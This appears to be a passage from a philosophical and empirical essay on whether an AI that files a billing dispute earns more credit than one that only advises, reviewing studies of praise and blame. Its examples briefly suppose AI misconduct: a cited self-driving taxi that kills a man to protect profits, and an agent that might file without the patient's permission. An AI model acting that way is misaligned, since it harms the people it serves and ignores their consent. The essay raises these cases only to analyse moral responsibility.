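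An agent that files the dispute normally meets the requirement of intent, because its task is to remove the charge and so it aims at the refund. An AI that explains the rules may not meet it, because it may aim only at a correct answer and merely foresee that the patient will use it to win. But an adviser can also aim at the refund, for instance by picking the argument that this hospital is most likely to accept, and a filing agent can aim only at completing a form. Either kind of AI can therefore meet the requirement or fail it.

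The mens rea asymmetry especially disadvantages an AI that answers questions for millions of people. Its answers will foreseeably help some of them do harm and many more do good. If it intends neither, it can deserve blame for the harm but no praise for the good.

### Motive

Intending a good outcome doesn't earn praise if the motive is wrong. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing on purpose, but in Kant's view the honesty has no moral worth, so the shopkeeper earns no moral credit for it. Nomy Arpaly holds that a praiseworthy act must show good will, which she explains as responsiveness to moral reasons. Such a reason might be that the patient doesn't owe the money, or that the bill is causing hardship.

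Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can meet this requirement. They rely on Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of good will as desiring what is right or good for its own sake. Their main example is a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would reduce its profits. The taxi lacks a desire to avoid killing people, which its designers could easily have given it and which would have made it stop. They conclude that the taxi is blameworthy in the limited sense that it is correct to think badly of it and disapprove of what it did, though this leaves open whether it should be punished. In the same sense, a healthcare robot shows good will if a desire to relieve suffering explains what it does. On this account an AI can deserve blame more easily than praise, because it can be blameworthy for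 lacking a good desire, but to be praiseworthy it must have one and act on it.

Whether machines have desires depends on what a desire is, and Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories. A desire might be a disposition to do whatever one represents as leading to some result, or a state whose function is to cause such behavior. It might also be a feature of a reward system, where a system desires something if it is built so that representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. They think some AI systems have desires according to all three theories. The fourth theory ties desires to feelings such as pleasure, and they leave open whether machines have desires in that sense.

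The reward theory implies, awkwardly, that an AI rewarded in training for users' approval desires that approval, and wins a refund on the hospital bill for roughly the reason that Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change. Many deployed models also stop learning from rewards once training ends, so it is unclear whether they still have desires on this theory. The first theory avoids that problem because a trained model keeps its dispositions.

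Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers design a robot's goals, so the robot resembles a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a ruthless driver is ruthless whatever made him so, even if his history makes it unfair to punish him. By the same reasoning, kindness that comes from training is still kindness, much as it is in people raised to be kind.

An AI can have the same motive whether it files for a patient or only advises. The same model, with the same concern for patients, might file for one patient and explain the rules to another only because the first had given it access to the hospital's website. Either approach can also come from a bad motive. A company could build an AI that files everything in order to keep patients dependent on a subscription, or one that only advises in order to avoid being sued.

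Luck might still produce a difference. Telech suggests in a dissertation on praise that unforeseen good consequences can give the recipient reason to be more grateful, even though they don't make the benefactor any more benevolent. If gratitude is sometimes a form of praise, then two equally well-meaning helpers can deserve different amounts of it. An adviser depends more on this kind of luck, because the patient may lose the letter or give up after the first call. But this matters only when the outcomes differ, and the symmetry view is supposed to favor the filing agent when both patients get their $1,000.

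### Reliability

Philip Pettit's requirement concerns what the helper would have done in other circumstances. *Restating the claims* (2018), his reply to critics, distinguishes the richer goods of attachment, virtue and respect from "thin" benefits such as care, truth-telling and restraint. Someone who tells you the truth today gives you a thin benefit, but to treat you honestly, they must also be ready to tell you the truth when it is inconvenient. Doing evil has no matching requirement, since a single lie can wrong you even if the liar would have been truthful on any other day. This is why Pettit sees a close link between doing good and being good. The requirement would also explain why people give the chairman so little praise, because he would have approved the program even if it had damaged the environment.

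Pettit's requirement is about whether the AI would still have helped if the patient had been rude, or if the hospital had been one of the developer's biggest customers. An adviser can meet this requirement while an efficient filing agent fails it. The filing agent may seem to have the advantage because it gets the refund even if the patient is exhausted or bad at writing letters, but this shows only that the result is reliable, not that the agent would have helped in those other cases.

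Respect is a harder test for agents that act than for advisers. If an agent doesn't file without permission only because it lacks the patient's password, it hasn't shown respect, because it might have filed if it had the password. An adviser with no access to the patient's accounts never faces that choice, so its restraint is little evidence of respect. An agent that has the password and still asks first has shown respect.

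Reliability is at least easier to check in an AI than in a person. A developer can test the same model on thousands of variations of the case, changing the patient's manners or the size of the bill, which nobody can do with a clerk. If the model behaves the same way in real use, the test results are good evidence of whether it meets Pettit's requirement, but not of why.

### The sceptic's case

All of these requirements assume that an AI can intend things and act from motives. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models can't do so in the sense that matters for responsibility. In Keshet's view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action, recognize the action as its own and answer for it. This requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the agent's thoughts are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature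 only for the people who read it, and a faulty thermometer malfunctions without being mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and select a piece, often with some randomness, and Keshet argues that random selection isn't choice.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a wider dispute in which sceptics say that AI systems act in accordance with reasons but not for them. A route planner that avoids a flooded road acts in accordance with the driver's reason to stay safe, but it has no concern for the driver. Likewise, an AI might write an honest letter to the hospital without caring about honesty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it.

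Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but a model still produces one letter and not another when the randomness is switched off. Keshet's description of training covers learning to predict existing text, during which the model doesn't sample its own outputs, but developers also train many current agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Altehenger and colleagues offer this kind of learning as a basis for desire. None of this refutes Keshet's central point, that nothing matters to the system itself.

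List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a more practical way to answer such questions. A system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. List's test is whether viewing a system this way explains its behavior well, as it does for people, who also consist of mindless parts. List does not claim that current systems pass. An agent that answers the hospital's objections and changes its approach over several weeks probably provides better evidence of goals than an AI that gives one answer. But the adviser may have just as much control over what it writes, even if we have less evidence of it. An AI that passed the test still might not deserve praise, since a free agent can act from bad motives.

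If Keshet is right, neither AI deserves praise, so neither deserves more than the other. The same argument rules out blame, so a sceptic can accept Anthropic's locksmith comparison as guidance on how heavily Claude should weigh different harms, but not as a description of what Claude would deserve.

### Praise as a tool

Praise may be worth giving even if its target doesn't deserve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian approach, on which praise recognizes that a person freely chose the deed. A functional account focuses instead on what praise does. Holroyd (2024) argues in *Proleptic praise* that praise can succeed even when the person praised rejects it, by affirming values and pressing the rest of the audience to share them. If so, it can perhaps also succeed when its target is unable to appreciate it. Praising an AI for explaining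 a bill patiently could tell other users and developers that patience is worth having.

Other functions of praise carry over to AI less easily. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, connect praise with finding people who will cooperate in the future and building relationships with them. A patient benefits from knowing which AI to rely on next time, but may have no relationship with it to strengthen.

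Reinforcement may work better on AI systems than on people. Douven and colleagues call praise for unforeseen benefits pointless, because a side effect that played no part in someone's deliberations can't have motivated them. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on foresight. If a developer turns users' approval into a training reward, the reward strengthens whatever the model did, including things that worked by luck. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, also expects models to act more consistently on their values if people treat them as moral agents, but this prediction isn't based on an experiment.

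A sceptic can accept these benefits and still deny that the AI deserves anything. Altehenger and colleagues point out that blame can be useful overall and still be unfitting, just as it is unfitting to be amused by a joke that isn't funny. The functional reply shows at most that praising an AI can be worthwhile. It also gives no general reason to praise filing more than advising, or the reverse, since it is useful to praise whatever people should want more of. A developer who rewards a model more for filing than for equally successful advice gives direct benefits extra weight in practice, whatever anyone believes about desert.

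### Does the developer inherit the credit?

Keshet leaves responsibility with the people who design, deploy and use AI systems. Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, raises the possibility of responsibility gaps for praise as well as blame, where an AI produces an outcome for which no person is responsible. A developer can't fill such a gap merely by owning the system, because developers must also meet the requirements of intent, motive and reliability.

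The people who built the billing agent did not know about this patient, but they may have intended to help people with wrong bills. That intention is probably specific enough, since donors to a famine fund can deserve praise for helping people they will never meet. Motive is a bigger obstacle. Unlike Knobe's chairman, a company that wants only subscription revenue intends the benefit it produces, because it needs the refunds to sell its product. But it has the same motive as Kant's shopkeeper, and on Pettit's view it also matters whether the company would keep helping patients if this became less profitable. Individual engineers may have better motives than their employer.

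Developers of filing agents do not automatically deserve more praise than developers of advisers. Both act through a system they built, but developers of advisers also depend on the patient deciding to use the advice. If they built the adviser so that patients could fight the next bill alone, that dependence was part of what they intended. The patient who makes the calls may also deserve some of the praise.

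Taking the blame for an AI's mistakes is different from taking the credit for its successes. Nyholm and Lang, writing with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby in 2023, propose that people involved in opaque healthcare AI should voluntarily accept some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. A hospital that does this takes on a burden and gives patients someone to turn to, whereas a developer who claims undeserved praise gives up nothing and may draw attention away from the people who earned it. If nobody deserves praise for a refund, the patient still has the money, so there may be no need to find someone to praise.

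### What a sceptic can keep

Credit as share doesn't require a praiseworthy agent. A farmer can ask how much of a good harvest came from a new irrigation pump and how much from the rain without admiring either, and the patient can ask how much of the $1,000 came from the AI's work. Credit as weight doesn't require a praiseworthy agent either, since a designer has to choose a weight even for an AI with no more inner life than the pump. Someone who doubts that an AI can deserve praise can't argue for extra weight on the grounds that the AI would deserve more for filing. They would have to argue from what happens to patients.

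## How do people praise good deeds compared with how they blame bad ones?

People thank and scold AI systems whether or not the systems deserve it, presumably out of habits they formed with other people. If praise worked the same way as blame, people who blame someone more for doing harm than for letting it happen would also praise someone more for doing good than for letting it happen. Psychologists have tested this with stories about human agents, and their results conflict. The experiments compare acting with not acting, but an adviser does act, so the results apply only indirectly to the choice between filing a dispute and explaining how to file one.

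### Does acting earn more praise than not acting?

Bostyn and Roets compared praise and blame for acting and for not acting in *The morality of action* (2016). Anderson and colleagues describe one experiment in which participants blamed a person more for stepping out of the way of a cart, which then hit other people, than for failing to jump in front of a cart to stop it. But participants gave similar praise for jumping in front of the cart to protect others and for staying in its path to protect them. Two of the three experiments found an asymmetry between good and bad deeds.

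This counts against the idea that directness affects praise the same way it affects blame, but the example is extreme. Both people who earned praise put themselves in front of a moving cart. When the sacrifice is that large, other factors, including whether the person moved, may matter little.

*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) used smaller sacrifices and got a different result. In two London laboratory studies, each with 40 volunteers, the volunteers judged a long series of choices that they believed earlier participants had made. Each choice traded money for the chooser against painful electric shocks for a stranger. One option took effect if the chooser did nothing, and the chooser could switch to the other by pressing a key within a time limit. The same help or harm could therefore come from acting or from doing nothing,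 at the same cost to the chooser. The volunteers rated each choice on a scale from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy).

Acting lowered the ratings of harmful choices by 0.060 in the first study and 0.046 in the second. It raised the ratings of helpful choices by 0.065 and 0.057. So directness increased praise about as much as it increased blame, as one would expect if the symmetry view is right. The effect was about the same for choosers with kind and selfish records. It appeared in both studies, even though raters in the first might receive shocks because of another volunteer's decisions, while raters in the second had just made such decisions themselves.

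For choosers with selfish records, sparing the stranger one more shock raised the rating by an estimated 0.03, so acting earned as much extra praise as sparing roughly two shocks. The options differed by up to nine shocks. The statistical model added a fixed amount for acting, regardless of the number of shocks, and did not test whether the bonus grew with the benefit. The result therefore does not support a directness weight, a number by which to multiply a benefit that the agent produced by its own action.

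*Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) reports a third pattern. In the study, 465 American online workers imagined flipping a switch or leaving it alone, then rated how positive and desirable the behavior was from 1 to 7. When the behavior saved energy, flipping the switch scored 6.40 and leaving it alone scored 5.82. When it wasted energy, the scores were 3.13 and 3.19. Acting therefore raised ratings when the outcome was good and made no difference when it was bad, which is nearly the reverse of the cart result.

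A later experiment with 990 people, drawn from a nationally representative sample, varied what participants knew about the purpose of the behavior as well as its outcome. The last column gives Cohen's d for the gap between the two averages.

| What participants knew | Flipping the switch | Not flipping it | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome nor purpose | 5.31 | 3.68 | 0.84 |
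| It served a purpose | 5.56 | 4.62 | 0.52 |
| It had a good outcome | 5.89 | 5.26 | 0.43 |
| It served a purpose and had a good outcome | 5.51 | 5.34 | 0.09 |
| It had a bad outcome | 3.15 | 3.25 | 0.07, favoring inaction |

People favored action more when they knew less. Sunderrajan and Albarracín conclude that people assume actions have better outcomes and clearer purposes than inactions, and that the assumption about outcomes matters more. Once participants knew that the outcome was good and the behavior was intentional, they rated acting almost no better than not acting. If that carried over to the hospital bill, there would be little reason to expect extra credit for filing, because both patients in the example get their $1,000 and both AIs may be aiming at the refund. But participants were rating their own imagined behavior, not praising anyone, and turning off a light has little moral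 significance.

Anderson and colleagues' review includes two more results relevant to directness. In four studies of "causal deviance", where an outcome comes about differently from the way the agent planned, Pizarro and colleagues found no asymmetry between good and bad deeds. In a 1988 study of success and failure at a task, Bohner and colleagues found that prompting people to think about causes increased praise but didn't change blame. This may be because people look for causes unprompted when something goes wrong but seldom do when it goes right. If so, a patient may see little difference between an AI that filed for the refund and one that advised on it, but may see more if asked "who got you this money?"

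Together, the studies suggest that acting earns some extra praise when the sacrifice is modest and observers have to guess what the person intended. None of the studies includes someone who helps another person do a good deed. Siegel and colleagues list the contrast between direct and indirect causes as a topic for future studies.

### Control, intention and the harshness of blame

A person's control over an act, like the act's directness, might affect praise and blame differently. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, ran three experiments with stories about people who acted either deliberately or on an uncontrollable impulse. Participants blamed impulsive bad deeds less than deliberate ones, but they praised impulsive good deeds as much as deliberate ones.

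The difference seems to come from people's assumptions about what the agent would endorse on reflection. A man who hits someone in a rage may be ashamed of it an hour later, so the rage isn't fully his, whereas a man who gives his coat to a stranger on impulse will probably still be glad he did. It is unclear whether people would make the same generous assumption about an AI that files a dispute without weighing whether it should.

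Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, tested whether blame is stronger than praise by comparing bad and good deeds that people rated as equally negative and positive. For instance, setting fire to one's own house for the insurance money scored −4.53 on a scale from −5 to +5, and paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction scored +4.53. Across four studies with about 750 people, blame was stronger on average (d = 0.34), but the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 0.64, and blame clearly exceeded praise in only some samples. In the last study, the good and bad deeds differed only in a verb, so that a woman named Tracy either stole from a children's charity or donated to it. Blame was stronger, at 5.84 against 5.10 on a seven-point scale, when participants answered only one kind of question, but there was no reliable difference when they answered a mixture of questions about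 blame, praise and intention.

A more consistent result was that people grade blame more finely than praise. In one of the studies, 55 adults waiting at a transit center judged people who had thought about a good or bad deed, wanted to do it, planned it, or done it. Blame rose from 1.20 for thinking to 1.88 for wanting and 2.51 for planning, while praise changed little, at 1.28, 1.24 and 1.58. Across three samples, the effect size for this difference was d = 0.67. Praise rose sharply once the person had done the deed, and in this sample it rose by at least as much as blame did. Guglielmo and Malle suggest that praise works best as a reward for finished deeds, since praising good intentions too early might make people less likely to follow through.

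If praise depends on completion, an AI that files a patient's letter would get more praise than one that advises a patient who never sends it, but no more than one that advises a patient who sends it and wins.

Guglielmo and Malle also cite Wiltermuth and colleagues (2010), who found that how strongly a person tends to condemn bad deeds is unrelated to how strongly that person tends to praise good ones. This matters for the symmetry view in particular, because someone who condemns direct harm very severely may not praise direct benefit as strongly.

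*Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) compared the roles of intention and outcome in blame and praise. In the first study, 623 people in China read stories about harm and another 628 read stories about help. The stories varied whether the main character expected to harm or help someone and whether anyone was harmed or helped. Participants' ratings of intention predicted blame more strongly than their ratings of outcome did, with standardized coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26. For praise, the coefficients were closer, at 0.44 for intention and 0.51 for outcome.

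The gap for blame is large and the gap for praise is small, so it would be too strong to say that people ignore intention when they praise. The result for blame also depended on the participant's perspective. When people imagined being the victim, outcome predicted their blame better than intention did (0.52 against 0.40), similar to the pattern when they praised someone who had helped them (0.58 against 0.36). So part of the difference between praise and blame may come from asking bystanders. A patient judging an AI that handled their own bill is not a bystander, and might praise or blame it mostly based on whether the charge went away.

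The harmful stories involved things like insecticide and bad sushi, while the helpful ones involved a lost necklace or a ski slope, so the two sets differed in more than whether they described harm or help. Still, the finding fits an earlier result from Douven and colleagues, in which readers praised leaders for benefits the leaders had not foreseen.

### Does a bigger benefit earn more praise?

Findings on this question seem to conflict. Anderson and colleagues say that the size of an outcome matters more for blame than for praise. They draw partly on Klein and Epley (2014), who found that people thought worse of someone who divided money selfishly than of someone who divided it equally, but thought no better of someone who gave it all away. Gneezy and Epley (2014) similarly found that people thought worse of breaking a promise than of keeping it, but thought no better of exceeding it.

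*Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, published online in December 2024) found the opposite in four preregistered experiments with 1,617 participants. (Rajen Anderson is an author of both papers.) Each participant compared two people or companies that had done the same kind of thing in different amounts, and rated how much more praise or blame was deserved by the one that had done more, from 1 (both deserved the same) to 7 (one deserved much more).

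| What the two had done | Difference in praise | Difference in blame | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave or stole money, gave or stole food, volunteered or vandalized | 3.33 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Gave to charity, or stole from an employer, $350 and $250 | 2.94 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Cleaned up, or sprayed, illegal graffiti for 200 and 100 hours | 3.71 | 2.77 | 0.48 |
| Rescued, or killed in testing, 700 and 400 animals | 3.49 | 3.00 | 0.24 |

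Most of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. Anderson and colleagues note that people take account of the size of a good deed when they see two deeds side by side, but not when they see one alone. Tan and colleagues always showed people two. Comparison also changed people's verdicts on the drug company's price rise. A patient who has used only one AI has nothing to compare it with, unlike a developer testing two versions.

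Tan and colleagues' own explanation is that bad deeds provoke emotion, which makes people less sensitive to amounts. The evidence for this is thin. In the graffiti experiment, people judging the vandalism described their approach as more emotional than people judging the cleanup did, but the averages were 2.38 and 1.87 on a scale where 7 was the emotional end, so both groups considered their approach fairly unemotional. The test was also correlational, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of that.

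A simpler possibility is that participants were praising the sacrifice. Someone who gives $350 gives up more than someone who gives $250, but a thief who takes $350 gives up no more than one who takes $250. In all four experiments, the larger good deed probably also required more money, time or effort.

The shock experiments don't show that people respond less to the size of a benefit than to the size of a harm, although Anderson and colleagues cite Siegel and colleagues for that claim. In the first study, the published estimates per shock were 0.031 for harmful choices and 0.027 for helpful ones, which leans slightly toward blame. In the second, they were 0.029 and 0.034, which leans slightly toward praise.

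### Sacrifice or good achieved?

*Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving* (Johnson, 2019) separated what a donor gives up from what the donation achieves. In one story, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity, which uses the money to cure either one child or ten children of blindness. The 533 Americans who passed the attention check each read only one version of a story and rated how praiseworthy the donation was from 0 to 10.

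A tenfold increase in the donation raised praise by 0.40 points. A tenfold increase in the number of people helped raised it by about 0.16 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Johnson concludes that praise depends on personal sacrifice rather than social good, and argues that this is because sacrifice is better evidence of character. Donors control how much they give but not what the charity achieves with it.

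The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that people clearly rewarded sacrifice, but it is less clear that they rewarded it more than results. The effect of sacrifice was small, since a $2,000 gift earned only about 0.8 points more than a $20 gift. The published coefficients, 0.40 for sacrifice and 0.08 for benefit, are also not directly comparable. Johnson coded the two levels of benefit two units apart, so the benefit coefficient has to be doubled first, and the margins of error then overlap a good deal.

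Johnson's second study, with 509 people, added the detail that the donor already gave away about 30% of a modest salary. A tenfold increase in the donation then raised praise by 0.25 points, and a tenfold increase in the number of people helped raised it by about 0.28. So when people already know what someone is like, sacrifice seems to be weaker evidence of their character, and the good achieved counts about as much as the sacrifice. Johnson had not predicted the effect of the number of people helped and advises caution about it.

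People take effort, like sacrifice, as a sign of how much a goal matters to someone. But effort affects blame as well as praise, since working hard at a deed makes a person seem kinder if the deed is kind and crueler if it is cruel. Bigman and Tamir (2016) ran seven studies on effort, and Anderson and colleagues count none of them as showing an asymmetry between good and bad deeds.

### Why praise might work differently

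Anderson and colleagues offer the leading explanation of these patterns. They argue that mistaken blame is dangerous because the person blamed may be punished or excluded, and may resent the accuser or retaliate. People therefore examine the action carefully before blaming someone, checking who caused the harm, whether they meant it and how bad it was. Misplaced praise carries little risk, because hardly anyone minds receiving it. On their account, praise serves mainly to build relationships, so people can be vague about the deed as long as they learn something about the person's character. The conference abstract *New Empirical Study on Standing to Praise* (2026) describes this social view of praise as increasingly influential, and adds that praise also communicates norms.

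The account predicts that people consider motive when they praise, and they do. They give less praise to someone who helps grudgingly, benefits from helping or brags about it afterwards, and more to someone who decides to help without hesitating. This doesn't conflict with the finding that praise depends on outcomes, because Li and colleagues varied whether the helper expected to help, not whether the helper was selfish.

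Anderson and colleagues found 22 published papers that compared praise with blame, or good deeds with bad ones more broadly, and judged that 20 of them contained asymmetries consistent with their theory. Most of the papers are about intention or the size of the outcome, so the count is less direct evidence about causation than it sounds. Of the few about causation, the cart experiments fit the theory, the causal deviance studies do not, and the shock experiments are counted among the 20 even though acting affected praise and blame about equally.

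Anderson and colleagues cite *Praise-many, blame-fewer* (Schein et al., 2020), a paper on responsibility in groups, as evidence that people spread praise more widely than blame. Praise doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so the patient in the billing example can greatly admire the AI, the friend who suggested it and the clerk who finally dropped the charge, without admiring any of them less because of the others. Shares of credit for the refund do have to add up, but an adviser's smaller share doesn't by itself mean that people will praise it less.

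### Praise for what nobody had to do

*Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies of what earns praise and what people learn from hearing it. In the first, 150 Americans each named one action they considered a duty and one that went beyond duty. On a seven-point scale, they rated going beyond duty as deserving more praise than doing the duty (5.53 against 3.84, d = 0.76), and skipping it as deserving less blame (3.26 against 4.81). They also thought they were less likely to go beyond duty than to do the duty.

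Participants chose their own examples, so the two kinds of action differed in other ways too. Among the examples that involved another person, duties were nearly always to someone close, such as a parent or child, while actions beyond duty were usually for a stranger. Some of the extra praise may therefore have been for helping strangers or for making greater sacrifices.

In a preliminary survey for the later studies, 100 people predicted that someone who received praise for an action would repeat it, with an average rating of 6.34 out of 7. But when other participants saw someone praised for a good deed in an unfamiliar setting, such as a foreign country, they inferred that the deed was less common there and that people didn't have to do it, and they judged that someone would be less likely to do it. Praise can therefore encourage the person who receives it while leading observers to think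 the behavior is optional.

Other acts meet a moral standard without impressing anyone. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) points out that people sometimes use positive moral words without expressing admiration. For example, someone might agree that a cashier who gives the right change is honest, but not admire the cashier for it.

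### A tireless agent with a routine task

An AI that files billing disputes lacks almost everything that earns people praise. Filing is what the patient asked for and what the product is built to do. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro observe that saving a life is less likely to seem beyond duty for a doctor than for an engineer, because it is part of a doctor's job. By the same reasoning, filing agents' successes will look more ordinary as the agents become more common. The agent also doesn't lose an evening to the paperwork, get tired of waiting on hold, or pay for the computing.

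The AI that only gives advice also sacrifices nothing, since answering the question is what it exists to do. The patient gives something up by writing the letter and making two phone calls. So if praise follows effort, there is more effort to praise when the AI advises than when it files, but that effort is the patient's.

So the way people ordinarily give praise probably doesn't favor either AI much. Either one might stand out by doing something unexpected, such as noticing a second wrong charge that the patient had missed. A filing agent has more ways to exceed its instructions, but some of them, such as disputing the second charge without asking, would be intrusive.

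Familiarity might change what people reward. Participants in Johnson's second study already knew that the donor was generous, and they gave about as much weight to results as to sacrifice. Someone who has relied on the same AI for a year may similarly stop looking for signs of character and care mainly about whether it gets refunds. That would favor whichever AI succeeds more often. The usual signs of character are also poor evidence when the helper is an AI. A person who agrees to help at once and sounds happy about it reveals something about their character, whereas an AI's speed depends on its hardware and its cheerful tone may be a design decision.

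The findings about norms suggest that people should take some care over what they praise AI systems for. If users praise an agent for asking permission before sending a letter in their name, others may conclude that asking is a courtesy rather than a requirement.

### A habit or a norm?

Nobody would accept these habits as principles for deciding what an AI should do. If sacrifice deserves extra credit, the agent should prefer a method that costs $50 in computing to an equally good one that costs $1. If exceeding a promise is worth no more than keeping it, an agent that had promised to recover $500 should be indifferent to recovering $1,000. And whether the size of a benefit matters would depend on whether the agent's designer had been shown one case or two. Giving extra weight to direct benefits therefore needs more justification than a pattern in people's ratings.

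Some of these habits make sense as ways of giving praise. Encouraging people to do what they might not otherwise do is more useful than applauding them for not stealing, and it is reasonable to care about motive when choosing friends. These are reasons to admire people in certain ways, but they don't imply that a stranger's $1,000 is worth more if it arrived through an impressive act.

The best evidence for the symmetry view comes from the shock experiments, where acting increased praise as well as blame. A defender could say that this judgment should count as evidence because philosophers routinely treat widely shared judgments about cases that way. But acting may have earned more praise because it was better evidence of a good motive, even if directness had no value of its own. A chooser who pressed the key certainly wanted to spare the stranger, while one who did nothing might have wanted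 the same thing or might have hesitated until the time ran out. The light-switch results support this explanation, since the advantage of acting nearly vanished when participants knew both the purpose and the outcome.

Under this explanation, the filing agent has no clear advantage. An AI that writes out which charge is wrong and how to dispute it has also done something, so people don't have to guess whether it meant to help or merely failed to respond. To show that people value directness for its own sake, an experimenter would have to ask participants to judge two helpers with the same motive, effort and result, only one of whom acts through another person.

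## Do people give more credit to AI systems that act than to those that advise?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Several have measured how much praise or responsibility people give an AI when something goes well, but most include only an AI that acts or only an AI that advises. One pair of studies covered both roles with different groups of people, but the researchers never compared the groups. The results suggest that people are willing to credit an AI in either role, and that an adviser doesn't obviously get less credit.

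### A robot that acts

Washington and Friedman (2025) studied how people divide praise and blame between a robot and its owner in *The Double Standard of Ownership*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 746 US residents, and the first two included robots. In the first, 165 people read about a robot, Ari, that wanders away from its owner, Kenny, at a park and meets a boy who has dropped his teddy bear in a pond. Ari either gives the bear back or runs away with it. Participants rated who deserved more praise or blame from 1 (definitely Ari) to 7 (definitely Kenny), with 4 meaning both equally. Their answers were 1.47 points closer to Kenny for blame than for praise. The gap was 2.41 points when Ari was a pet and 1.73 when Ari was Kenny's child, but there was no reliable gap when Ari was an employee.

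A rating of 4 on that scale could mean that both deserve a lot or that neither deserves much, so in the second experiment 179 people rated the praise or blame due to the robot and the owner separately, from 1 (none) to 7 (very much). The robot attacks a man who has entered its owner's gated backyard. The man is a criminal in the good version and an elderly neighbor with dementia in the bad version. People blamed the owner 0.98 points more than the robot for the attack on the neighbor, but praised the robot 0.69 points more than the owner for the attack on the criminal. The robot got 2.17 points more praise than blame. For the owner, the difference was 0.51 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

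People were much readier to praise the robot than to blame it, whereas Guglielmo and Malle found that people judging other people tend, if anything, to blame more strongly than they praise. Washington and Friedman suggest that robots, dogs and young children seem like poor targets for blame because they lack autonomy and sophisticated mental abilities, and that these abilities matter less for praise. If so, people can praise a robot without thinking it is a responsible agent. Washington and Friedman also suggest that the difference could arise because owners have a duty to stop their property from doing harm but no duty to make it do good.

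Participants might also have praised the robot because they were surprised to see a robot do something heroic. Washington and Friedman checked this in their third experiment, but only with dogs. People praised a dog and its owner about equally when each did the same good deed, so surprise probably hadn't inflated the praise for dogs, though it could still have inflated the praise for robots.

Neither story is much like the hospital bill. Kenny never asked Ari to rescue the bear. A patient who tells an agent to dispute a charge has started the process and may deserve more praise than Kenny did. The results for employees might be a better guide. In the second experiment, when Ari was an employee working as a security guard, people gave the guard more praise than the employer (by 2.29 points) and more blame (by 1.64). Washington and Friedman expect that people may come to judge very sophisticated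 robots the same way. A billing agent that people saw as an employee would then get most of the praise for a refund and most of the blame for a botched dispute.

These experiments show that a robot that acts gets more praise than an owner who did nothing. Defenders of all three views can accept that, because an idle owner has contributed very little. The experiments can't show that acting gets more credit than advising, because the robot never advises anyone. Owners who deliberately hand a task to a machine may get more credit than idle ones. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) let participants raise or cut the pay of people who had delegated a task. Participants treated successful delegation to a machine about the same as successful delegation to a human.

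### AI systems that advise

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) comes closest to comparing good and bad outcomes for an AI adviser. Its 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car has the right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can only warn the driver, by speaking or vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or avoids the crash. On a scale from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), participants rated whether the driver and the AI were responsible.

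| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the AI's rating when it was on | +47 | +137 |
| Change in the driver's rating when the AI was on | −28 | −43 |
| Driver compared with the active AI | Driver 68 points higher | About equal (14 points apart) |

When the assistant was on, people rated it 86 points more responsible for the avoided crash than for the crash. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated. Participants mostly described the AI as a tool, but they didn't treat it like an ordinary one. When another 194 people read crash stories about a warning system without AI, turning the system on did not reliably change how responsible they rated it or the driver.

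An AI that only advises can therefore get about as much responsibility for a good outcome as the person who acts. This is evidence against the assumption that people barely notice advisers. But it doesn't refute the symmetry view, because Longin and colleagues didn't test an AI that braked by itself, and people might have rated such an AI as even more responsible.

The 86-point gap also needs careful interpretation. If the assistant gave an equally good warning in both versions, it helped avoid the crash in one but did nothing to cause it in the other, so it bore much less responsibility for the bad outcome. A fairer comparison would include bad advice that leads to a crash. Longin and colleagues also tested the two outcomes on separate samples, with 388 people reading about crashes and 358 about avoided crashes. They connect their result to an "other-serving bias" that Palmeira and colleagues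 found, in which people tend to see human advisers as having more control over good outcomes than over bad ones.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) did include bad advice. Real people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The points were later converted to money. Some people first read advice to choose the selfish or the prosocial option, written by another person or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the choices and divided responsibility for each one on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's).

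| What the decision-maker did | Human adviser's score | AI adviser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Followed prosocial advice | 37.50 | 34.95 |
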